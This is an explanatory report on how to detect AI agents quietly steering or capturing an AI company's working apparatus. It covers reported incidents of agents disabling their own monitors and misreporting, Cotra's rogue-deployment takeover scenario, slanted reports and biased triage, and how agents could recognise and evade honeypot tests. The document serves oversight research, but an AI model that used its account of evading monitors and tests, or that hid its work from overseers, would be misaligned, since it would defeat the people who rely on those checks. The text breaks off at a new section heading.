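# How to detect AI agents steering an AI company whose leaders and charter have not changed

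## What it means for AI agents to take over a company's working apparatus

An AI company consists of people who hold authority, rules that bind them, and a working apparatus, which is the much larger body of staff and tools that does the work. At the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents now make up a growing part of that apparatus. An agent is a program built around a language model that can run commands, edit files, launch experiments and write up the results, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. Agents therefore do much of the work and also describe it to the people in charge. They could gain effective control of a company with no visible change in its leadership, and people would need a way to detect this.

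### Leadership, charter and apparatus

A company's leadership is the executives and board who hold formal authority over it. Its charter is its written purpose, governance rules and safety commitments. Its apparatus is the staff, software and AI agents that carry out the leadership's decisions and supply the information those decisions are based on. Whoever controls the apparatus therefore controls whether and how decisions are carried out, and much of what the leadership knows when making them.

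AI agents can take over a company's working apparatus while its leaders and charter stay the same. In a hypothetical case, a board resolves that the company will finish a safety study of its new model before it trains a larger one. Agents schedule the experiments, write the code and draft the weekly report that the executives read. Over two months, the agents repeatedly schedule other jobs ahead of the study, each time for a plausible technical reason. In the weekly report, they describe the delays as routine and the early results as reassuring, and they omit two runs that went badly. The executives have no other source of information, and they approve the larger training run. Every signature is genuine, but the agents controlled the order of the work and the information the executives relied on.

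Steering is influence by agents on the company's work toward ends that its leadership did not choose. One slanted summary is enough to count. Apparatus capture is the far end of the same scale: a state in which AI agents, not the leadership, effectively determine what the apparatus does, while leadership and charter stay in place. There is no sharp border between a little steering and capture. Detection is worth most early on, because a leadership that starts looking late has to investigate with the very tools it suspects. (An agent's "ends" need no inner life. The word means the outcomes that its actions reliably push toward.)

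All of this assumes internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own AI models in its research, engineering and operations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". The broader definition used here also includes models that the company sells to customers and its own engineers use.

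### What capture is not

The mark of capture is that the company's apparatus persistently delivers the old result, or the new one in name only, after the leadership asks for something different. Capture differs from dependence on software. Many companies could not issue payslips or build their product without certain programs, but when the leadership changes an instruction, ordinary software either follows it or fails, without finding another way to produce the old result.

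An executive's power grab differs from an AI takeover in that a person ends up in charge. If a chief executive secretly trained the company's models to serve him rather than the board, the agents would steer the company toward ends that the rest of the leadership did not choose. But he would have chosen those ends, and a board or a court could hold him to account. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish loss of control to "scheming" systems, which covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend, from an undetected accumulation of power that could disrupt democratic institutions. The two might look much alike in the company's records, since either could involve weakened monitors and gaps in the logs. An investigator would not know from an alarm alone whether to suspect an AI system or an executive.

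A single agent can break a rule without capturing the company. Suppose a programmer asks for working code, and the agent edits the tests so that its faulty code passes. This is steering in the smallest sense, since the programmer got something he did not choose, but the effect may well end with the task. Capture requires influence that persists across tasks and agents and reaches the decisions about what the company does next. Ten thousand agents that each faked a test result would be a serious quality problem. They could also influence the company's direction if their faults all happened to favor the same option in next year's research plan, and checking any one result might not reveal this.

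### How much of the work agents already do

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises, and the AI does most of the work itself. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and found no measured area at AL5. It said that AI either collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting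 point as 1% in March. During August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions.

An older measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. The Next Web covered it under the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the figure at over 90%, so "most of the code" is about as precise as one can be. Code volume is also a rough guide to who makes decisions, because a thousand routine lines may matter less than one line that sets which experiment runs first.

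These numbers come from the developers themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal work records, including Slack messages, which outsiders cannot freely consult. On 5 November 2026, METR, an independent research organization in Berkeley that studies AI risk, published a partial outside check, based on an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*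 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized one of METR's findings, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He conceded that Anthropic's extensive redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

A manager who hands over a task but can still inspect it, redirect it or take it back has delegated it, and AL4 by definition includes a human supervisor, so none of this is capture. The figures do bear on the opportunity for capture. The Next Web notes that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. When human attention is scarce, having a supervisor on paper is increasingly weak evidence that he checked the work closely.

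### Cotra's sequence

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who studies how humans might lose control of advanced AI, described how a company that delegates work to AI agents could end up captured by them. She had just helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She explained much of her reasoning in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*.

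The takeover starts when agents inside a company obtain the sort of access an employee has and use it to launch more agents on the company's systems without human knowledge or permission. These hidden agents are called a rogue deployment. Cotra imagines 100 or 1,000 of them, maybe 10,000, using too little computing power to be noticed. They would be free of the assigned tasks and limited budgets given to agents that humans launch, so Cotra thinks even agents with quite mundane goals would gain from creating them.

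The hidden agents then compromise the monitoring systems that would otherwise find and remove them. This can extend to the AI that investigators use. Cotra and her co-authors relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of the July incident, even though it was among the models that had taken part in the attack. She does not believe it held anything back, but she says her team would have had great difficulty telling if it had.

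The company, meanwhile, notices nothing and keeps buying computing power and training new models, one every few weeks on Cotra's account. The hidden agents try to recruit each new model. They might send it instructions once it is running or, if they have deeper access to the company's systems, corrupt its training data. Each generation is more capable than the last, and so better at concealing and expanding the deployment.

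Meanwhile, the company hands more work to AI agents for ordinary commercial reasons, which hides the foothold. Cotra describes it as "buried beneath the ocean of people voluntarily handing off stuff to AI agents". A strange result would not expose it, because agents make strange mistakes anyway and a tired engineer will blame another one on sloppiness. Eventually, the hidden agents effectively control the company and the development of its future models. This happens before the later part of Cotra's scenario, which extends to governments and armies that have come to rely on those models.

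Some steps in this scenario are much better supported than others. Delegation to AI agents is already happening and doesn't require rogue agents. Whether agents can gain a foothold depends on their skill and the company's security, both of which people can test. The middle of the scenario is the weakest part, because a hidden group of agents has to survive several generations of models, recruit each one and stay coordinated throughout. Nobody has observed anything like that. Cotra grants that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice such a group, though she doubts that twice the time would guarantee that they do.

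She said that this foothold, a covert and persistent rogue deployment, might already be possible, and that if it was not, it was "quite likely to be possible within six months" unless companies improved their security dramatically. Counted from the end of August 2026, the six months end at the end of February 2027. Her forecast is about what agents will be able to do, and she did not predict that they would start such a deployment or control a company by then.

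About half of that time had passed by late November, and the incidents OpenAI disclosed in the interval fall short of a hidden deployment. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reported that on 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It said it was still trying to determine whether the models had followed instructions overzealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written, but never run, scripts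 to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient.

Recent news supports Cotra's view of the pace of AI development, which drives the later steps. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The forecast is still unresolved, and a February with no visible incident would not refute it, because an ability that no agent uses can be detected only by testing for it.

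### The case that current agents lack long-range aims

Cotra's path requires agents to work for months to keep humans from noticing them. In most recorded misconduct, agents had a more immediate goal, which was to complete a task or appear to have completed it. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, as quoted in the Hindustan Times, calls the models' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The agents' most ambitious efforts were attempts to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to examine their work.

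Cotra herself supplies the best evidence for this side. She and her co-authors read the agents' transcripts. A transcript records one agent's run, including its actions and, where the company keeps it, its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Cotra says the agents in these transcripts "barely even thought about humans". When a later group of agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's computing cluster, they were so conspicuous that the security team quickly shut them down. Agents trying to gain a lasting foothold would hardly have behaved that way.

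Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the same events as a significant loss of control, in which OpenAI lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents. His description is compatible with OpenAI's. The agents' behavior suggested no aim beyond a better test score, and they took over part of the company's infrastructure because it helped with the score.

Cotra doesn't find the agents' indifference to humans reassuring, because she thinks it was probably an accident of the situation. The agents had read a paper describing an automated check of their transcripts, and they planned around that check. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks they would probably have made an equally ambitious effort against the humans, without needing to be more capable. She also points to the growing scale of cheating. A year earlier, a typical cheat was over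 in minutes, while the July projects ran for about five days, involved dozens to hundreds of agents, and included work on general resources that had no immediate use, such as better internet access. Her extrapolation is reasonable, but it rests on a single incident, and her team could not test it because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved.

The argument from short-range aims also has a gap that does not depend on Cotra's extrapolation. Under the definition above, agents capture the apparatus if they determine what it does, whether or not they planned to seize it. If most of the agents in a company try to make their work look successful, and agents also write the reports, then the reports will be biased toward success on every project at once, and the leaders will allocate money and computing power accordingly. This would happen even though no agent had an aim that outlasts its task.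 It is unknown whether the bias could grow strong enough to count as capture, but it would count as steering, and a search for conspirators would not find it.

### Tripwires, misses and false alarms

Nobody has publicly documented a case of apparatus capture. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have been likely to notice one.

The simplest way to improve the chances of detection is a tripwire, which is set up in advance so that a given kind of misconduct produces a visible signal. For example, a company might leave fake passwords in a folder that no assigned task requires anyone to open, and the security team gets an alert if somebody uses one. A honeypot task is a more elaborate trap, a staged situation that looks like real work and lets observers see whether an agent misbehaves. Analysts can also compare current activity with a baseline, the record of normal behavior,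 or compare the agents' results with those of a human-only canary project, which people carry out without AI agents to provide that comparison. A company can also give outside evaluators employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, which is known as embedded assessment.

All of these can miss real steering or raise a false alarm when there is none. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. At an AI company whose agents make a billion decisions a month, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise a thousand false alarms a month, or more than thirty a day. Someone has to investigate each of them, and if another agent does it, that agent has to be checked for steering too.

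The less often a detector misses, the more its silence lowers the estimated odds of capture. If a detector would catch nine captures in ten and rarely gives a false alarm, its silence cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were before, compared with about nine tenths for a detector that would catch only one in ten. Unlike smoke detectors and burglar alarms, detectors for AI agents can also miss because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognize a test as a test. A model that recognizes a honeypot task as a test may behave well on it for that reason.

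If one family of models does the work, reads the logs and drafts the material for the auditors, one fault in that family can disable several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Where it is possible, five detectors that raise no alarm may provide little more assurance than one.

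## Signs that agents are steering the work

Detecting steering requires evidence that people can read, count or compare. Occasionally this evidence will be a single act, such as an agent giving itself access that its instructions forbid. More often, each act will look ordinary, and the evidence will be a pattern across hundreds of acts or an outcome, such as a research program that drifts from the plan its leaders approved.

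### Five routes and their traces

Agents can steer by choosing which options reach a decision-maker. For example, a research lead might ask for the three most promising experiments, and an agent might consider nine before listing three. The lead chooses freely among those three and has no reason to ask about the other six. Agents can also pass on every option but filter or frame the reports about them, as in the earlier hypothetical case of the weekly report that left out two bad runs.

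Agents can steer less obviously by doing some work worse than other work. If they debug most experiments thoroughly but one team's carelessly, that team's idea will look like a dead end, and the company may drop it for what seems a sound scientific reason. Agents can also accumulate permissions and resources that let them do more later. Stix and colleagues worry that scheming systems could do this undetected during ordinary AI research. Agents that prepare training data, or write the tests used to grade a new model, can shape their successors. Over time this may matter most, since the company will use the new model to check the agents' work.

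| Route | Trace in a single act | Trace in a pattern of acts | Trace in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing options | The agent's notes contain an option that it left off the list | Options of one kind rarely reach the list | A fresh search by people finds good options that leaders never saw |
| Filtering or framing reports | A report omits or softens a result in the raw data | Omissions and mild wording favor the same projects | Leaders' picture of a project differs from what an independent check finds |
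| Doing some work worse | A bug or shallow analysis that the agent had the skill to avoid | Quality drops on one class of task but not on others of similar difficulty | A line of research fails under the agents and succeeds when people repeat it |
| Accumulating permissions and resources | A grant of access broader than the task needs | Exceptions outlive the tasks that justified them | Agents hold access or computing power that no person decided to give them |
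| Shaping successor models | An unexplained change to training data or a grading script | Separate changes push the new model toward the same trait | The new model shares a preference with earlier ones that nobody specified |

Outcomes are the easiest signs to notice but the hardest to attribute, because a research program can fall behind for dozens of reasons. A log can tie a single act to one agent, but almost every act in the table has an innocent explanation. Permissions are the best case for an investigator, since computer systems can record each grant automatically and an administrator can check whether the task required it. Missing options are the worst case, because an investigator can find out what the agent left out only if the company keeps the agent's notes.

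### The compute-triage example

A fictional company has more requests for computing power than its clusters can serve. Written rules settle most conflicts, but sometimes two projects want the same slot and the rules do not rank one above the other. In these contested cases, agents choose and write a short justification. One project is always a capability project, meant to make models more powerful, and the other is a safety project. The two classes have equally good claims overall, so an unbiased process would favor each half the time, but the agents favor capability projects 55% of the time.

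Agents can bias the choice between projects by treating data readiness as decisive one day and deadlines the next, which no rule forbids. On Monday, they might choose a capability project over a safety project because only the capability project's data is ready. On Tuesday, they might choose another capability project, even though its data is not ready, because its deadline is closer. Both justifications would be true, and a manager who looked into either decision would approve it.

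Even with every document in hand, an investigator could not point to a wrong decision. About five in every 100 come out differently than they would have under an unbiased process, but nothing marks those five. A single win for a capability project is 1.1 times as likely from the biased agents as from unbiased ones (0.55 divided by 0.50), which is next to no evidence. Only the count is informative, and a count of 100 is too small to rule out luck. (If an agent's chain of thought stated the preference outright, that one transcript would be worth more than the count. The example assumes that none does.)

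Over 1,000 contested cases, this bias gives capability projects 550 slots and safety projects 450, so the capability side gets 22% more. If the results from those slots influence the next budget, the gap can widen further. The example assumes that an unbiased process would give capability projects 50% of the contested slots. A real company would have to work out that share, and if its capability teams filed somewhat better requests, 55% could be correct.

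### Why ordinary reports miss it

The fictional company's monthly computing report covers how fully the clusters were used, how long projects waited and how many requests the agents settled on time. These figures could all be excellent, but nobody has asked for the contested cases split by class of project. If an executive did ask, agents would decide which cases count as contested and which class each project belongs to, so she would be relying on the same system she was trying to check.

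Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or a legislature, delegates work to an agent, who then knows more about the work than the principal does. In this theory, an agent is any person or body that acts for another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's classic 1976 account to AI. In that account, delegation has three costs: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct, and a residual loss, which is the value lost when the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have made. In the triage example, the residual loss is the harm done by about five decisions in 100.

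Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe three ways a legislature can learn what its bureaucrats are doing. It can monitor them directly, but that takes so much time that it defeats much of the purpose of delegating. It can rely on the bureaucrats' own reports, though they may be reluctant to reveal what they know. Or it can listen to an informed third party, who may have reasons to mislead it. They argue that a legislature that keeps its power to reward and punish has still abdicated if it can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones. The board of an AI company could end up in the same position, with the power to overrule any decision about computing power but no reason to overrule a particular one, because it couldn't tell which decisions were harmful.

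Lying takes an opportunity and a motive. Since the opportunity is always there, their remedy is for the principal to design institutions that leave informants with little motive to lie. This is hard to apply to software. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that the economic and legal theory of agency developed around human beings.

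*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. Its decisions can still diverge from the principal's wishes, because nobody can specify the objective completely and because the agent acts on information the principal never sees. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The claim about interests may not hold for every model, but it suggests that detectors should measure divergence before considering motive.

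### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes police-patrol oversight, in which the overseer looks for trouble using its own resources, from fire-alarm oversight, in which it waits for someone better placed to notice and report a problem. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still gives these terms a section in its oversight manual. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) recounts the 1984 paper's argument that alarms are more efficient for Congress, and that a legislature which seldom patrols has not necessarily given up on oversight.

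That argument holds only if people can tell when an agency has harmed them. In the compute-triage example, safety teams lose 55 contested cases in 100 instead of 50, each time for a plausible reason, and no single team sees enough cases to notice. If an agent leaves a researcher's proposal off a list, the researcher may not even know the list existed.

The alarms that people do raise may also be misleading. Cameron and Gordon compare the clients of a government agency to students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. They also describe research on courts in which a judge with extreme views raises the alarm so often that the higher court learns to ignore her. Complaints about a queue for computing power would have both problems, since most teams think their own request deserved to win and the winners don't complain.

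For this reason, detectors of steering are mostly patrols:

- **Honeypot tasks** are patrols, because the company decides when and where to stage them.
- **Human-only canary projects** are patrols too, and expensive ones, since people have to do work that agents could have done.
- **Independently held logs** support patrols by giving inspectors a record that the agents do not control. They reveal nothing until someone reads them.
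- **Anomaly detection** is a patrol by software and a fire alarm for the executives, who hear about the activity only when the software flags it. Lupia and McCubbins count a bureaucrat's report on his own work as a fire alarm, and a warning system built on the same model as the agents comes uncomfortably close to that.
- **Outside audits** are patrols by a third party. The auditors choose what to inspect, but the leaders depend on what the auditors tell them, so the auditors' own interests matter.

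### What tests of a single model miss

Most safety frameworks for advanced AI concentrate on the model, such as whether it deceives or pursues goals of its own. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines what these frameworks leave out. It draws on public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, and assumes the company has monitoring, human code review and restricted permissions. It then analyzes the company with three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how parts interact.

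One analysis used a method called STECA to check whether the companies' published plans assign every control to someone. The plans named the mechanisms that enforce access rules but not who writes and updates those rules. Code reviewers judge each change separately, and the plans assigned nobody to judge the combined effect of the changes, which is the same gap as in the compute-triage problem. The plans also named someone who could expand a model's internal deployment but nobody with the authority to cut it back.

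A second method, STPA, showed how a control can fail even when nothing in it is broken. Timing was a recurring cause. For example, staff might shut an agent down too late to prevent damage because the alert sat in a queue or approval was slow.

FRAM, the remaining method, asks whether ordinary work can wear down controls that function as designed. The researchers found four ways in which it might:

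- Staff grant more exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, so several safeguards loosen together under the same pressure to get work done.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitors remain calibrated to the old one.
- Agents write a growing share of the tests and documentation against which staff judge later work, so a bias in the agents becomes part of the baseline.
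- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and end up confirming the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues think that even a careful reviewer is prone to this.

None of this requires an agent with a strategy, and no test of the model alone would reveal it. The hazards in the study are only possibilities, though, and the researchers say they have not confirmed any of them in practice. FRAM calls for direct observation of how people work, but the researchers had only published accounts of how the work should go, and they used language models to suggest candidate patterns. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against the controls.

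The most useful tool is a list of measures, including the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code relative to what reviewers can handle. A company could start recording these today. Carlucci and colleagues note that current AI regulation generally does not require anyone to disclose them.

### The IST's warning indicators

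The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, approached the problem from intelligence work. During the Cold War, analysts listed the preparations that an enemy would make before an attack and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the method to AI. An indicator, in their terms, is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. They proposed seven indicators in February 2026:

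- **Scheming**, in the sense already given. Signs include gaps in the chain of thought and invented justifications.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or settings with weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, including by leaving out key information.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by concealing errors.
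- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or data beyond what the system may use. Unusual permission requests and unexpected network connections are signs.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to produce the right results in training.
- **Model and behavior drift:** a gradual decline in truthfulness, reasoning quality or compliance with safety guidelines.

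Several of these match the routes above. Resource acquisition corresponds to accumulating permissions, and deception covers slanted reports. The IST team also counts attempts to influence the training data of future models as deception.

The compute-triage agents would be much harder to place on Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but their levels depend largely on how widespread incidents are. Level 2 involves isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 a consistent pattern of them, and Level 4 widespread incidents. Agents that make one defensible decision after another cause no incidents, so they would not add to the count.

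Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments or real use, but concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both can be true, because a model can misbehave in an experiment and remain entirely under control. But some of their evidence is weak. For example, they class insecure code as goal misgeneralization, citing an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of AI-generated code, although careless human programmers also write insecure code.

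### Telling steering from error and advice

The hardest objection to looking for steering is that it may look just like honest mistakes and good advice, which would leave a detector with nothing to find. An agent that writes insecure code may have made a mistake, and one that leaves out a result may have misjudged its importance. Executives who follow an agent's advice may simply have found it convincing.

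If agents were only making random mistakes, they would hurt capability and safety projects about equally. A bias that persists over thousands of comparable cases counts as steering if the leaders did not choose it, even if it is only a quirk of the agents' training.

The company would still want to know whether the bias was a quirk or a strategy, because a strategic agent might resist the repair. Staff could submit pairs of requests that are identical except for the class of project. If the agents' choice follows the class, their written justifications do not explain it. Staff could also correct the bias. If the triage evens out but the agents' work on safety projects then gets worse, a simple quirk becomes a poor explanation. The strongest evidence of a strategy would be a bias that disappears whenever the agents have reason to think someone is checking.

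Advice needs a different test. A leader who has seen the relevant options and results and then follows an agent's recommendation has made her own decision, however persuasive the agent was. It would be evidence of steering if the agents had withheld something that would have changed her mind. To check, people working without the agents could reassemble the full evidence behind a sample of past decisions and ask the leaders to decide again. In the triage example, showing them the count would be enough. If they endorse 55 to 45, it becomes company policy. If they order equal treatment, the company can check the next few thousand cases to see whether the order had any effect.

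This test becomes less reliable as the leaders rely more on the agents for information. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a distinction by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio between active loss of control, where an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. After a year of slanted briefings, executives might sincerely endorse the 55 to 45 split, but their endorsement would be little evidence of whether they would have chosen it with better information. A board member with other sources of information would be a better judge.

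## Honeypot tasks disguised as ordinary work

The people who stage a honeypot task know in advance what honest work on it would look like, which is rarely true of a real incident.

Asking agents how they would behave is easier than staging a task, but unreliable. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took hostile action against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) rebuilt the situation in a simulation and compared what seven models did with what they said when questioned. Six of the seven often went ahead with the action in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The gap between actions and answers depended on how the question was worded, and with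 a simpler question it was clear in only three models.

### Building one

Staff start by choosing the misconduct to test for. It has to be specific enough for a reader to confirm, such as "leaves the two worst runs out of the summary" rather than "slants its reports". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, which is close to the steering this report is about. For each scenario, they wrote down what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like.

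The next step is to build a believable opportunity. Souly and colleagues assembled each scenario from four parts: the aim of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the work the agent had to do (such as writing training data or summarizing experiments), whether the model under study was the agent itself, and whether the agent worked alone or with a user. They changed one part at a time to see which ones mattered. Two of the four models tested often refused to help when the aim concerned safety, but refused much less often when it was an ordinary one, such as improving mathematics. Telling the agent that it was the model under study made no overall difference to refusals.

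The agent also has to be able to take the opportunity. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never completed the forbidden act, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, and only secondarily harm or the limits of its assignment. An agent that tries to misbehave and is blocked can get the same score as one that never tries. The AISI team therefore recorded how far each run got through five stages of increasingly serious misconduct.

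The honeypot then has to reach the agent the way real tasks do, through the same queue, with the same tools and from a plausible requester. AISI worked outside the companies and had to imitate all this. It used Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the user and invents the agent's tool outputs, and added a close copy of the setup of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Without this to guide it, the model running the test tended to supply suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake outputs. An AI company can put staged tasks in its real queue, but it must keep their invented results out of real decisions.

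Staff record everything the agent did, the state of its files before and after, and its chain of thought if the company keeps it. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again when the agent refuses or remarks that it may be in a test, so one scenario can yield several attempts, and the result depends on which of them staff count. Souly and colleagues reported the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts separately. Counting only the last attempt would miss most of the suspicion that led to the rewinding.

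Finally, staff need a rule for what counts as failure, preferably written before the run. In the AISI study, a language model graded the transcripts and flagged a few as sabotage. People read a subset of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the agent had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. The study confirmed no sabotage by any of its four models. Refusals need a separate rule, because an agent that openly declines a task has not steered anything. Its managers can still give the work to someone else.

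### Invented scenarios and rebuilt transcripts

Staff can invent a scenario to test exactly the temptation they care about, but models recognize such scenarios very easily. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried an alternative at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the model under test write the next response. They then gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from an evaluation.

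The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of the rebuilt ones. Many of the clues were crude, such as questions phrased like an exam or a request for a file with a typical test name.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files and call services that change over time. Williams and colleagues took roughly 120,000 transcripts of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used another model to simulate the agent's tool outputs. A judge model was asked to tell a real continuation of a transcript from a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood on the day of the transcript, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access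 to network services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

Souly and colleagues found that a realistic setting solves only part of the problem, because the task itself can make a model suspicious, just as a fake-looking tool output or other flaw in the environment can. When the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks through their setup, the best model could tell the resulting transcripts from AISI's real Claude Code transcripts only 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. The models could still tell when the same setup was used for sabotage scenarios, and they often cited how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

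Rebuilt transcripts have the opposite weakness, since most real work doesn't tempt a model to misbehave. They are good for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, though even there one behavior was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as Williams and colleagues had forecast. For detecting steering, the most promising design is probably a real internal transcript in which staff change one thing. For example, they might add a bad result to a folder of experiments and ask the model for the usual summary. Any change could reveal the test to the model, so staff would also have to check that the altered transcripts look realistic.

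### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that an agent is steering, and that it misbehaves with probability q when it faces an opportunity and sees no test. Suppose also that it recognizes a honeypot with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. It fails a given honeypot only if it doesn't recognize it and also takes the opportunity, which has probability q(1 − r). It passes with probability 1 − q(1 − r). If the honeypots are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is

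(1 − q(1 − r))^n

Suppose an agent misbehaves in one opportunity out of 20 (q = 0.05). If it never recognizes a test, 59 honeypots give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, reaching the same chance takes 598.

The formula also shows how much a clean record should lower suspicion. Suppose an honest agent always passes, and the leaders initially think there is a 10% chance that the agent is steering. At r = 0.9, a steering agent passes 59 honeypots with probability 0.744. The chance that the agent is steering after 59 clean results is therefore 0.1 × 0.744 divided by (0.1 × 0.744 + 0.9), or 7.6%. The table gives the result for other values of r.

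| Chance of recognizing a test (r) | Honeypots needed for 95% detection | Chance of steering after 59 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 119 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 598 | 7.6% |
| 0.99 | 5,990 | 9.7% |
| 1 | No number is enough | 10% |

A grader that misses failures weakens the test as much as an agent that recognizes honeypots does. If the grader misses half of all failures, the company needs 119 honeypots even when the agent recognizes none of them.

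### Why copies are not independent

The table assumes that each honeypot is an independent test. Running 598 honeypots on 598 agents usually doesn't meet that assumption, because the agents tend to be copies of one model. If one copy notices that the staged requests all come from an employee who never replies, the other copies will probably notice too.

In the extreme case, the model recognizes either every honeypot of a given design or none of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it recognizes them all. The average r is still 0.9, but a steering model now has at least a 90% chance of passing every test, however many there are. If the leadership starts with a 10% estimate that the model is steering, clean results can never lower that estimate below about 9.1%. If the tests were independent, 598 clean results would lower it to about 0.6%.

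The chance that a model misbehaves has the same problem. Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger they never tried. If every honeypot lacks the trigger, repeating them won't reveal the sabotage. A company therefore learns more from 20 honeypots that differ in author, setting and temptation than from 500 variations on one. It should also distrust old results after it updates the model, because the new model may recognize designs that the old one didn't.

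### How often models recognize tests

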